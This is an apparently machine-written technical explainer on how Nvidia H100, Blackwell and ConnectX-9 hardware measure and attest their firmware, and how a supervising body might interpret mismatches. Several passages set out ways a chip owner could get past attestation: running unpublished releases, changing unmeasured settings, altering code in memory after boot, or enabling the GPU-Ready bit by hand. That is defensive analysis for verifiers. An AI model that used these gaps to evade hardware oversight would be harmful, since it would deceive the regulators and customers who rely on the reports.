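# Firmware measurement mismatches in the attestation of AI accelerators

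## What it means for a chip to measure and report its firmware

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic behind training and running neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. It contains several small processors that start the chip, manage its memory and protect its keys. Each runs its own software, called firmware, below the operating system. Through attestation, the chip proves to an outside party which firmware it started with. During start-up, the chip records a short fingerprint, called a *measurement*, of each piece of firmware and of certain settings. On request, it signs the list of measurements with its own secret key and sends this attestation report to a verifier, a program or organisation that compares each measurement with the values the manufacturer has published. A measurement that equals none of the published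 values is a mismatch.

Cloud customers use attestation to decide whether to send confidential data to a machine they do not own. A regulator or treaty body could also use it to check whether the accelerators in a data centre still run the firmware they should. In both cases the result is hard to interpret, because unaltered chips sometimes fail attestation and altered chips can pass it.

### What the firmware does, and why someone might change it

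Nvidia documents little of the H100's internals. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together a description from open driver code, patents and their own experiments. The Foundation Security Processor goes through its own signature checks early in start-up, then checks the signatures on firmware for other parts of the chip. The GPU System Processor (GSP) acts as the control plane, initialising the GPU and managing its resources. A Secure Processor, SEC2, wipes sensitive memory and probably also switches the chip into its confidential mode and generates the attestation report. SEC2's role in attestation is uncertain because Nvidia attributed that job to the Foundation Security Processor in a talk but to SEC2 in Nvidia's patents.

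Much of this code is stored outside the chip. According to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of Nvidia's driver documentation, the GSP's firmware files are distributed with the driver and installed on the host computer's disk. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* covered a single 62-megabyte addition of such files to the Linux firmware collection. One part of Nvidia's proprietary driver runs on the host's main processor and the other on the GSP. When the driver starts the GPU, it first places the GSP images in ordinary, unprotected host memory. Whoever runs the machine can access the files there, so the chip checks their signatures before running them.

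Security researchers usually assume that people tamper with firmware to steal data. Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the host and may reflash the card's start-up firmware (the VBIOS) or update its other firmware. When confidential mode is off, the host's administrators can read the GPU's memory directly, including any customer data in it. Firmware that secretly weakened the mode's protection would give an operator the same access while the mode appeared to be on.

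Supervision would add other motives for tampering. Suppose, for illustration, that firmware limited how many accelerators could work on one job, or counted the computation a chip performed and kept a log for inspectors. An owner losing money because of the limit would want firmware without it, and an owner with an undeclared training run would want firmware that undercounted. The likely tamperer would then be the chip's lawful owner, who has physical possession, administrator rights and plenty of time.

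### Hashes

Most measurements are cryptographic hashes. A hash function takes a file of practically any length and computes a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces a 256-bit digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's specification, calls such functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that produces a given digest, or to find two different files with the same digest. Any change to the file will, with very high probability, change the digest.

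A toy case shows how. Imagine firmware one byte long, consisting of the character "2". In binary that byte is 00110010. Flip the last bit and it becomes 00110011, the character "3". The SHA-256 digests of the two, in hexadecimal, begin and end like this:

- "2": d4735e3a 265e16ee … ec13ab35
- "3": 4e074085 62bedb8b … 29b49fce

The full digests differ in 130 of their 256 bits. Digests of two unrelated files would differ in about 128 bits on average, so the number of differing bits doesn't show how similar the files are. A verifier who expected the first digest and received the second learns that something changed, but not what or how much, and can't tell from the mismatch whether someone corrected a spelling in an error message or deleted a usage limit.

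A verifier can try to identify the firmware behind an unexpected digest by hashing candidate files and checking whether any of them produces the same digest. This works well when the device is running a known file, such as last year's official release, but it can't identify firmware that nobody else has a copy of. Some measurements record a raw value, such as a setting, instead of a hash, and the verifier can see directly how that value differs from the expected one.

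### Secure boot and measured boot

A device can check its code in two ways before running it. Under secure boot, each stage of start-up verifies the manufacturer's digital signature on the next stage, and a failed signature halts start-up. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes measured boot as enforcing nothing. Each stage hashes the next one, stores the digest in a protected place and hands over control, whatever the digest is. Malicious firmware can therefore take over a machine that uses only measured boot, but if the scheme works, the firmware cannot remove the digest that an earlier stage recorded before running it.

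Measured boot can also distinguish between signed releases, which a signature check alone cannot do. A valid signature establishes that the manufacturer issued the code. An old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so secure boot will start it unless the device also refuses old versions. The old release has its own digest, so measured boot records which version ran.

The H100 both checks firmware signatures and records measurements, which affects how a verifier should interpret a mismatch. If the signature check covers a piece of firmware and works properly, a version that the owner altered never runs, so it never appears in a report. A mismatch for that piece should therefore come from code that Nvidia signed but the verifier does not list, or from a fault in the measuring. Firmware that Nvidia did not sign could cause the mismatch only if someone had also defeated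 the signature check, which is possible but much harder than editing a file. Settings and unsigned components can be changed without defeating that check.

Both schemes need a first stage that nothing earlier has checked, called the root of trust. It is usually code in read-only memory, together with the hardware that runs it. If the root of trust is wrong, every later digest may be wrong too.

### How a register keeps a history

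A computer may load dozens of components as it starts, and the security chip that keeps the record has little memory. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip found in many PCs and servers, deals with this by folding many measurements into one register. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, a study of how Linux and Windows machines use these registers, give the rule, which amounts to

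new = H(old || measurement)

where || means joining two strings end to end. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only *extend* it, which replaces the current value with the hash of that value and the new measurement together.

If a register starts at zero and two components have digests a and b, loading them in that order leaves the register at H(H(0 || a) || b). Loading them in reverse leaves it at H(H(0 || b) || a), an unrelated string. Leaving one out or measuring one twice also gives an unrelated string. The final value therefore represents the exact sequence of measurements since the last reset. It also varies, harmlessly, if two genuine components load in an order that changes from one start to the next.

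The formula also lets a component add measurements to the register without being able to remove earlier ones. Suppose a malicious component with digest x loads. The previous stage measures it first, so x is already in the register when the component gains control. To hide, the component would have to bring the register to the value T that an honest start-up leaves. This requires a string s for which H(current || s) = T, and finding a message that hashes to a given digest is one of the two tasks that the hash function makes infeasible. The protection assumes that the register returns to zero only when the whole machine restarts. Lacko and Švenda cite earlier work in which attackers reset certain TPMs separately from the rest of the machine and then recorded a clean history.

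Because the measurements are all folded together, one unexpected component anywhere in the sequence makes the final value unrecognisable. To find out which component it was, the verifier needs the event log, an ordinary file in which the machine lists each measurement. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and then checks each entry. A device can avoid the problem by reporting its measurements under separate numbers, as Nvidia's GPUs do with 64 records.

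### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for these exchanges in January 2023. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, separate the following roles:

- The **attester** is the device. It produces evidence, which here means the signed measurements.
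- The **verifier** appraises the evidence under a stated policy and issues a result.
- The **reference value provider**, typically the manufacturer, supplies the values that acceptable measurements should have.
- The **endorser**, also typically the manufacturer, vouches for what the evidence cannot show, such as the device's ability to measure and sign honestly.
- The **relying party** uses the result to decide something, for instance whether to send data.

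One organisation may hold several roles. For an H100, Nvidia is both the reference value provider and the endorser. A supervising body would be the relying party and might also run its own verifier. It would then not have to trust someone else's comparison, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the reference values. If Nvidia listed a release in which the usage limit did not work, chips running that release would still match those values.

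A failed appraisal also has a limited meaning in the architecture. By default, the relying party does not believe the device to be compliant, and a good result changes that. A bad result indicates that the device should not be treated as authorised and may need repair. This suits the document's example of a bank system that refuses to deal with a machine it cannot vouch for, because a mistaken refusal loses the bank only one transaction. An inspector who wants to accuse a data centre of tampering needs more evidence than a failed appraisal provides.

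### What counts as a mismatch

Let m be the measurement that a device reports at index i, and let R(i) be the set of reference values that the verifier allows at that index. A mismatch occurs at i when m is not in R(i).

R(i) is a set because more than one value may be acceptable, for example when a component has several approved versions. The tests a verifier may apply under the IETF architecture include equality, membership in a set, and falling within a range. Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's verifier as comparing each measurement with the allowed values on a "golden" list. In their account, a mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state, which does not establish that somebody altered it.

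Failures unrelated to the content of the firmware also stop the appraisal, but they are not mismatches. Examples are a signature that does not verify, a certificate that Nvidia has revoked, and a report that answers an old request.

Whether a device's report matches depends partly on the verifier's list. In the one-byte firmware example, suppose the manufacturer has released only version "2", so R(1) contains the digest beginning d473. The report of a device with a digest beginning 4e07 at index 1 does not match. If the manufacturer then releases version "3" and adds its digest to the list, the same report matches. A verifier still using the old list would keep flagging the device, even though nothing is wrong with it.

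A device is *modified* if someone has changed its code or settings from those the manufacturer approved, and unmodified otherwise. The comparison has two possible outcomes for each kind of device, which gives four cases.

| | All measurements match | At least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified device** | The expected result | False alarm: a genuine release missing from the list, or inconsistent measuring |
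| **Modified device** | Miss: the change lies in a part that nothing measured, or came after the measurement | Detection |

The verifier sees whether a device's measurement matches the expected value and has to infer from that whether the firmware has been tampered with. A mismatch reliably indicates tampering only to the extent that false alarms are rare compared with detections. A match reliably indicates intact firmware only to the extent that missed tampering is rare compared with matches from untampered devices. The hash function does not determine either ratio.

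False alarms happen on ordinary machines. Lacko and Švenda traced Linux systems built on systemd, a common set of start-up software, and found services whose measurements were inconsistent even without an attacker. These inconsistencies prevented reliable remote attestation on the affected machines.

### How a modified device can still match

An attacker who broke the hash function could in principle write altered firmware with the same digest as the original. Stealing the chip's signing key or subverting the root of trust would let the attacker report any digests at all. These attacks violate the assumptions that attestation relies on. A modified device can also match in two main ways while the hash, the key and the root of trust all work as designed.

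One reason altered firmware can still produce matching measurements is that the altered part was never measured. If a chip hashes components A and B but not C, someone can rewrite C completely without changing any reported value. A longer digest or a stronger signature would not reveal the change. A verifier needs to know the coverage, which is the set of components and settings that the measurements describe. Matching digests do not show this, so the verifier has to learn it from documentation or independent tests. Even on PCs, where the event log names each measured item, replaying the log shows only that its entries agree with the signed registers. Lacko and Švenda note that a scalable and reliable way to check that *every* component was measured did not yet exist, and they built their tracing tool to help with this.

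The code may also have changed after the chip measured it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which lets a remote party verify "what is running". The launch measurement describes the software running now only if nothing has changed since. Engineers call the interval between checking code and using it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

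A recent signature does not show that the measurements are recent. To stop a device from replaying an old report, the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, which the device includes in what it signs. This proves that the device signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in the report may be much older. Suppose a chip hashes its firmware when it starts on Monday, someone alters the running code in memory on Tuesday, and the verifier sends a nonce on Wednesday. If the chip keeps its start-up measurements, Wednesday's report will have a fresh nonce and a valid signature, and Monday's digest will still match the expected value even though the running code has changed.

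Restarting the chip before every inspection reveals only some alterations. If the altered code is in storage and the chip measures it as it boots, the new digest will differ. If the alteration existed only in memory, the restart erases it and the inspector's report shows no sign of it. RATA, a research design for small embedded processors, instead ties the report to the last time the program memory changed.

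## How an Nvidia H100 builds its attestation report and how it is checked

An H100 starts in stages, and each stage checks the next before handing over control. The same process produces the measurements and the key that signs them, so it determines which changes an attestation report can reveal. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed most of the sequence on a server with eight H100s, largely by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's driver and the chip. The earliest steps finish before the driver loads, so for those they relied on an answer an Nvidia engineer gave on the company's developer forum.

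### The start-up chain

In the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller …* (2024), the engineer gives the order as an external root of trust (if the board has one), then the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and SEC2.

The external root of trust is a separate chip on the circuit board, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736 controller. It controls the board's flash memory and handles updates to it. At power-on, the chip reads the FSP's firmware from flash, checks it and loads it. Code in the FSP's own read-only memory then checks the firmware again. Someone who rewrote the FSP's firmware in flash would have to defeat both checks, or only the FSP's own check on a board without the external chip.

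The GSP's firmware comes from the driver. According to Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and has finished its own start-up by the time the driver loads. The remaining steps, combining that documentation with the account by Gu and colleagues, are:

1. The driver places two signed images in ordinary host memory. One is a small loader, the GSP First Mutable Code (GSP-FMC). The other is the main GSP firmware, the GSP Resource Manager (GSP-RM).
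2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies its signature and starts it.
4. The loader copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory and verifies it there.
5. The loader points the GSP at the verified GSP-RM, which starts running.

In steps 3 and 4 the chip copies each image from host memory before checking it. If it checked the image first, the host's administrator, who can rewrite host memory at any moment, could swap the image before the chip copied it.

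The message in step 2 contains both the signature and the public key. Anyone could sign an image with their own key and send both, so the FSP must also have some way to recognise Nvidia's key, presumably a fingerprint of the key in read-only memory or fuses. The kernel documentation does not describe how the FSP does this.

Gu and colleagues could not determine how SEC2 starts. According to the engineer's forum answer, the GSP starts it, but the handover happens inside the chip, where they could not observe it. They also could not establish which processor produces the attestation report. It is the FSP according to the talk, SEC2 according to the patents, and the GSP according to the engineer, who wrote that one partition of the GSP's firmware handles the SPDM messages and another signs them. The certificates are consistent with the engineer's account, because the device's identity certificate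 corresponds to the GSP's read-only start-up code.

Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 signs the report, because users must trust both. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who has to trust all of Nvidia's firmware anyway. A supervising body has more reason to care, because a flaw in the signing firmware would undermine every measurement in the report. Unless the body knows which firmware signs, it can't tell which security updates matter most.

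In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register region four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 1,042 of the roughly 4.2 million locations still returned non-zero values. Nvidia has not published what most registers do, so the researchers could not say whether leaving those locations accessible is safe. If any of them hold settings that the host can change, the chip's configuration could differ from what it measured at start-up.

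### The keys and the five certificates

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each chip's fuses, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the key, which identifies the chip as a genuine Nvidia GPU.

The chip does not sign attestation reports with this key. During start-up it combines a fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. In outline:

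attestation key = KDF(fused secret, firmware measurements)

A key derivation function (KDF) produces the same key from the same inputs and an unrelated key if either input changes. The chip signs a certificate for the attestation key with its device identity key, then signs reports with the attestation key.

The derivation limits the damage from a stolen key. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in firmware version A to extract a chip's attestation key. When the owner installs the corrected version B, the chip derives a different key. The attacker can still sign false reports with the old key, but its certificate contains the fingerprint of version A, so a verifier that no longer accepts version A can reject them. This protection works only if the flawed firmware is part of the input to the derivation. The order of events in the account by Gu and colleagues suggests that the input includes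 the GSP's loader. Changes to firmware outside the input do not change the key and can show up only in the measurements.

Five certificates connect the attestation key to Nvidia. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The device identity key signs the attestation certificate, Nvidia's provisioning authority signs the device identity certificate, and the chain continues up to the self-signed root.

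Anyone can make a self-signed root certificate. A tampered driver could therefore supply a false root with a complete set of false certificates below it, and all the signatures would verify. To prevent this, the verifier discards the root that the driver supplies and uses its own stored copy.

### Requesting the measurements

The verifier asks for the measurements through SPDM, the industry standard for device attestation. The H100's attestation report is an SPDM 1.1 measurement response, according to Nvidia's description of the verifier. The details below come from version 1.4, DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), which keeps the same basic exchange.

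The verifier sends a request called GET_MEASUREMENTS. It can ask how many measurements the device has, or ask for a single one by its index, or for all of them. If it wants a signed answer, it sets a flag and includes a 32-byte nonce. The response contains:

- the measurements, in order of index
- a random number chosen by the device
- an "opaque" block, whose contents the standard leaves to the manufacturer
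- the signature

The signature ties the report to the verifier's nonce because it covers the request, which contains the nonce, as well as the response. A device indicates in advance whether it can produce fresh measurements on request. If it cannot, a verifier that needs fresh measurements has to arrange a reset first.

Each of the H100's 64 measurement records has a short header with its index, its length and a code for the type of thing measured, such as firmware or hardware configuration. In DMTF's format the headers take up 7 bytes. If every record held a 48-byte SHA-384 digest, the 64 records would come to 3,520 bytes, so a report that describes a whole GPU is smaller than a page of formatted text. (DMTF calls a single entry a measurement block and the full list a measurement record. Gu and colleagues call each entry a record, and so does this account.)

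DMTF lets the manufacturer decide what indices 1 to 239 mean, so index 9 can be firmware on one product and a configuration setting on another. A device can include a manifest that explains its own indices, but the standard does not require one for these entries. Nvidia gives the entries generic numbered names in its H100 reference files, so an outsider can learn that index 9 failed without learning which component it describes. Nvidia does document the entries for one of its network adapters.

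The opaque block of an H100 report identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier needs these to find the right reference values.

### The verifier's algorithm

Nvidia publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs), one for each driver release and one for each VBIOS release. The name "driver RIM" can be misleading. A user reports in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* that attestation still passed with a modified kernel driver loaded.

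As Gu and colleagues and Nvidia's documentation describe it, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the five certificates, substitutes its own root and verifies the signatures up the chain. It asks Nvidia's online certificate status service (OCSP) whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
2. It requests a report with a new nonce and verifies the signature, using the public key in the attestation certificate.
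3. It confirms that the report contains the nonce, and that the driver and VBIOS versions in the report agree with those it gets from the driver.
4. It fetches the manifests for those two versions. For each manifest it checks the format, the certificate chain (again with its own stored root), the revocation status and the signature.
5. It combines the reference values from both into one list. If both manifests have an active entry for the same index, it reports a conflict.
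6. It compares each measurement with the values allowed at its index.

In the notation of the previous section, the result of step 6 is a set of failing indices

D = { i : m(i) is not in R(i) }

where R(i) now comes from one of the two manifests. The measurements pass if D is empty. Suppose the VBIOS manifest allows digests a and b at index 4, and the driver manifest allows only c at index 5. A report with b and c at those indices passes. A report with b and d has D = {5}, and the GPU fails even if every other measurement matches. The verdict has no degrees. A debugging setting and a replaced copy of the GSP's firmware would both count as one failing index.

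Only active entries can conflict in step 5, which implies that a manifest can also contain inactive ones. The verifier presumably skips any index that has no active entry in either manifest, so it may not compare all 64 records.

Step 4 limits what a match shows, because the report determines which reference values apply. If an H100 runs a two-year-old driver, its report identifies that driver, the verifier fetches the matching old manifest, and the measurements agree. The match shows that the GPU runs a genuine release, but not that the release is recent or free of known flaws. To exclude old releases, a verifier needs its own rule about versions. Nvidia can also withdraw a release for everyone by revoking a certificate that the release's manifest depends on. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who encounter such a revocation that the driver or VBIOS is no longer usable.

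A false version number would not help someone who had altered the firmware, because the altered firmware would have to produce the digests of the release with that number.

### Who runs the comparison

Customers can send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which checks it and returns a signed result. Intel describes a setup where its service verifies the processor's confidential virtual machine and Nvidia's service verifies the GPU. Customers can also run the verifier themselves, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that a local verifier still gets its manifests and revocation responses from Nvidia's online services. For networks with no outside connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of the manifests and revocation responses on the customer's premises. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia.

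A supervising body with its own verifier could use stored copies to depend less on Nvidia's services from day to day, but it might then miss a recent revocation or flag a new release that the copies do not yet include.

Failing attestation does not disable the GPU. In the release notes for its confidential computing software, Nvidia (2025) says that in full confidential mode the driver accepts no work until a "GPU-Ready" bit is enabled. The attestation software can enable it after a successful check, but users can also do so by hand. This suits cloud customers, who have no reason to skip a check that protects their own data. The owner of a supervised data centre might have a reason to skip it, and could keep using GPUs that had failed. The supervising body would therefore have to collect the reports itself and impose its own consequences for failures.

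### Kinds of failure

Only step 6 compares measurements, but attestation can also fail at any other step. The troubleshooting guide lists 44 errors that Nvidia's older command-line verifier can produce, and only one of them is a measurement mismatch. The rest include certificate problems, timeouts, badly formatted files and a missing GPU.

Nvidia's software reports its results as named fields called claims. The table lists the fields for five important failures, as defined in version 3.0 of Nvidia's *GPU Claims*.

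| Failure | Claim field | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Bad signature on the report | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` is false | The contents of the report are unreliable |
| Revoked certificate | `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status` is "revoked" | Nvidia has withdrawn trust in the device or in a firmware or driver release |
| Missing manifest | `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-fetched` or `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-fetched` is false | The verifier lacks reference values for the comparison |
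| Firmware identifier mismatch | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` is false | The certificate and the report describe different firmware |
| Measurement mismatch | `measres` is "fail" | At least one measurement differs from its reference values |

If the report's signature is invalid, Nvidia lists corruption, tampering and a software bug in the device as possible causes, and advises users to request another report before contacting the company. Until a valid report arrives, the verifier has no evidence about the firmware, even if the measurements match the expected values, because anyone could have written them.

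**Revoked certificate.** The remedy depends on which certificate Nvidia revoked. If it belongs to the GPU's chain, the guide recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. If it belongs to a manifest, switching to another release solves the problem. The claims also include a warning field for certificates that Nvidia has put on hold rather than revoked. A GPU can suddenly acquire any of these statuses without a change to its firmware.

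A **missing manifest** can result from a network fault or a wrong file path, or it can mean that Nvidia has published no manifest for the version in the report. Across a data centre, a network fault should affect every GPU that the verifier tried to check at the time, while an unpublished release should affect only the GPUs running it. A supervising body could not dismiss failures confined to one release as a technical nuisance, because an owner who could run unpublished releases would avoid having the GPU's measurements compared with a manifest.

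**Firmware identifier mismatch.** The firmware identifier (FWID), a fingerprint of the firmware, appears in both the certificate and the report. In the scheme that Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes for network devices, it is a SHA-384 hash. If the firmware is part of the attestation key's derivation, different firmware should also give the GPU a different key, so checking a new report against an old certificate should fail the signature check too. A mismatched identifier with a valid signature would therefore suggest that the device's own reporting was faulty, or that someone had gained the use of its key, rather than that the certificate was old.

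The troubleshooting guide suggests two causes of a measurement mismatch: an unsupported version of the driver or VBIOS, and "devtools" mode, a setting for developers. Nvidia's release notes confirm that attestation is meant to fail in devtools mode. Neither cause involves tampering. H100s have also failed attestation after a reboot and after a memory repair.

If the mismatch persists in production mode with supported versions, the guide tells the user to stop using the system and find one that passes. This is sound advice for a customer whatever the cause, because the customer doesn't need to know what it was, but a supervising body does. Replacing the GPU would remove the mismatch without showing whether someone had tampered with the original.

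The detail available about a mismatch depends on the software. Version 1.0 of the remote service's claims includes `x-nvidia-mismatch-indexes`, which lists the failing indices, and `x-nvidia-mismatch-measurement-records`, which gives the reported and reference values for each. Nvidia's documentation lists neither field for versions 2.0 and 3.0, where `measres` gives only success or failure. The older command-line verifier prints the failing indices but counts from 0, whereas SPDM counts from 1, so its index 8 is presumably SPDM's index 9.

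The remote service can also return an error code with an empty claim instead of a list of results. It has error codes for a bad signature, a revoked certificate, a missing manifest and a firmware identifier mismatch, but it reports a measurement mismatch only in the claims. A body that stored only `measres` would not know which index failed, and for many failures it would have no value to store. If it kept the signed report and both manifests, it could repeat the comparison later and show the result to someone else.

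### Blackwell and later tools

Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, still uses signed measurements and Nvidia's reference manifests. In August 2025 Nvidia announced general availability of confidential mode on the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, with one GPU per confidential virtual machine. The mode required a new VBIOS and version 2.6.0 or later of the local verifier. By July 2026 Nvidia's account of the hardware root of trust also listed the newer HGX B300 among the Blackwell products. The GB10, a Blackwell chip that powers a small desktop computer, does not support confidential computing, according to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. A rule that required "Blackwell chips" to attest would therefore need to name the products.

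Sources differ on how Blackwell starts. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, much as the FSP does on the H100. According to Linux kernel documentation, Hopper and Blackwell use the same FSP-led sequence, and SEC2 has no part in it. Both accounts could be right if the sequence varies among Blackwell chips.

Data protection has improved for large jobs, which use many GPUs. On Hopper, Nvidia's mode for eight GPUs in one virtual machine does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. By June 2026, the tests in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* were running on eight B200s with that traffic encrypted. Encrypting the link keeps outsiders from reading or altering the data on it but does not add any firmware to the measurements.

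A confidential virtual machine and a GPU currently exchange encrypted data through a shared area of unprotected memory. Under the newer Trusted I/O designs from Intel and AMD, the GPU would access the virtual machine's private memory directly. The host would start the attestation, a trusted component on the processor's side would check the GPU's identity and measurements, and the virtual machine would make the final decision. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, while Nvidia's 590 driver still used the shared memory area on both generations.

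Nvidia has also replaced much of the software. Nvidia's *CPP SDK Examples* marks the Python examples as deprecated and refers programmers to the C++ toolkit, which has separate return codes for an invalid signature, a wrong nonce and a VBIOS version mismatch. Parts of the documentation are out of date. The architecture check in the newest version of the claims still lists only Ampere and Hopper, although Nvidia has published attestation examples for Blackwell.

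For this kind of attestation, the new toolkit must run inside a confidential virtual machine, according to Nvidia's installation instructions. A data centre that does not use confidential computing would have to change how it runs its GPUs before an inspector could obtain these reports. Boards with an external root-of-trust chip offer a partial alternative. The chip can answer SPDM requests about itself and the contents of the flash over a separate management connection, as the Nvidia engineer explains in the forum thread. Its answers would not cover the GSP firmware, which the driver loads from the host's disk.

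## Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network adapter: what each measured entry covers

Training a large neural network takes many servers that constantly exchange results. The ConnectX-9 adapter connects a server to the others over InfiniBand or Ethernet, at up to 800 gigabits per second according to Nvidia. Its firmware could matter to a supervising body nearly as much as the GPU's. If a rule limited how many accelerators could work on one job, the adapters would be a natural place to enforce it, because traffic between servers passes through them.

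The adapter's attestation report is also much easier to interpret than an H100's. For every index, Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* gives the type of value, what it describes and whether Nvidia publishes a reference value. Nvidia attests several other network products, including the older ConnectX-7, in the same way. It says that publishing reference values helps others build their own verifiers.

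### Value types

In SPDM, each measurement carries a one-byte code for the type of its value. The highest bit gives the form, 0 for a hash and 1 for a raw value. The other seven bits give the subject, and the ConnectX-9 uses three of the subjects that SPDM defines:

- 1 is mutable firmware, meaning code that an update can replace.
- 2 is hardware configuration, such as fuses and straps. (Straps are electrical connections that a chip reads at power-on to choose its settings.)
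- 3 is firmware configuration, meaning settings that the firmware follows.

The type 0x03 is therefore a hash of firmware configuration, and 0x83 (0x80 plus 0x03) is a raw firmware configuration value.

The codes only roughly indicate what each entry covers. Index 17 on the ConnectX-9 holds vendor and model numbers, but its code is the one for a raw firmware value. In Nvidia's *ConnectX-7 Measurements*, a hash of fuses and straps has the code for a firmware hash. A verifier that used only the codes would classify a hardware change on a ConnectX-7 as a firmware change, so verifiers also need the table.

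### The entries

The current format, version 1.3.0, defines 51 indices. Indices 19 to 49 are placeholders that the adapter fills with 0xFF under SPDM 1.1 and omits under later SPDM versions. That leaves 20 entries with content, and Nvidia publishes reference values for 16 of them.

| Index | What the entry describes | Form | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of the measurement format | Raw | Yes |
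| 2 | PSC firmware | Hash | Yes |
| 3, 4 | OEM configuration of the platform and NIC firmware | Hash | Yes |
| 5, 6 | Nvidia configuration of the platform and NIC firmware | Hash | Yes |
| 7, 8 | Version numbers of the platform and NIC firmware | Raw | Yes |
| 9, 10 | Security version numbers of the platform and NIC firmware | Raw | Yes |
| 11 | NIC firmware | Hash | Yes |
| 12 | Hardware configuration | Hash | No |
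| 13 | Instance-based hardware configuration | Hash | No |
| 14 | Debug-token status | Raw | Yes, all bits clear |
| 15, 16 | Firmware identifiers FWID-0 and FWID-1 | Raw | Yes |
| 17 | Vendor and model numbers | Raw | Yes |
| 18 | Minimum security version numbers | Raw | No |
| 50 | Debug-token configuration | Raw | No |
| 51 | Device identifiers in another format | Raw | Yes |

Indices 2 and 11 cover code. NIC stands for network interface controller, the part that moves the data. PSC, which Nvidia's table does not expand, presumably stands for Platform Security Controller, a processor that handles start-up and keys.

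The OEM (original equipment manufacturer) builds the card or server around Nvidia's chip. Indices 3 to 6 cover settings, but Nvidia does not list which settings go into each hash. It can publish a reference value only if correctly configured adapters all produce the same hash, so the hashes probably leave out anything a data centre chooses for itself. If a usage limit were one of those local settings, the owner could change it without causing a mismatch.

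A security version number is a counter that the manufacturer raises when a release fixes a serious flaw, so that a device can refuse firmware with a lower number. Index 18 gives the lowest numbers that the adapter accepts. Nvidia publishes no reference value for it, but a verifier can read the raw value and apply its own rule. Suppose Nvidia fixed a flaw in NIC security version 5, and an adapter runs version 5 with a minimum of 3. Its firmware matches during the inspection, but the owner could go back to version 3 afterward. A supervising body could prevent this by requiring a minimum of 5.

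### Measured entries that nobody compares

The adapter hashes its hardware configuration and signs the result at indices 12 and 13, but no reference value has been published for either. In the notation used earlier, R(12) and R(13) are empty, which taken literally would make every value a mismatch, so a verifier has to skip both indices. Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements*, which documents the external root-of-trust chips in its switch trays, instructs verifiers to ignore every index without a reference value. A changed fuse setting could therefore alter the digest at index 12 in a validly signed report, and the adapter would still pass.

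Nvidia gives two explanations for such omissions, and they are hard to reconcile. According to Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, the manifest for a network device lists only the measurements that affect its security. But on the ConnectX-7, the one hash without a reference value is the hash of fuses and straps, which Nvidia labels "IC Security Parameters". The explanation for the root-of-trust chips is more convincing. Nvidia leaves out values tied to one device, which differ between healthy units and so have no single correct reference. It also leaves out metadata such as build dates, and publishes references for only 28 of the 64 indices. Nvidia's *TPM Reference Measurements* applies a similar rule to TPM registers.

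This explains index 13, whose name includes "instance-based". Index 12 is harder to explain. Nvidia's table still listed a reference value for it in May 2026, but by August Nvidia had changed the entry to "No" for both the older and newer measurement formats. This suggests that Nvidia was correcting the documentation, though it may have withdrawn the value. Nvidia's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* listed a reference value for the same index on the switch chip.

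Index 15 may fill part of the gap. It repeats FWID-0, which Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* defines as a hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable code together. Because Nvidia publishes a reference value for index 15, the hashed configuration must be the same on all units of a model. Some hardware changes should therefore cause a mismatch at index 15, but Nvidia does not specify which.

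A verifier can cover the rest with its own baseline. At the first inspection of device d, it stores the signed value b(d, i) for each index i that has no reference value. At later inspections, it flags the device if

m(d, i) ≠ b(d, i)

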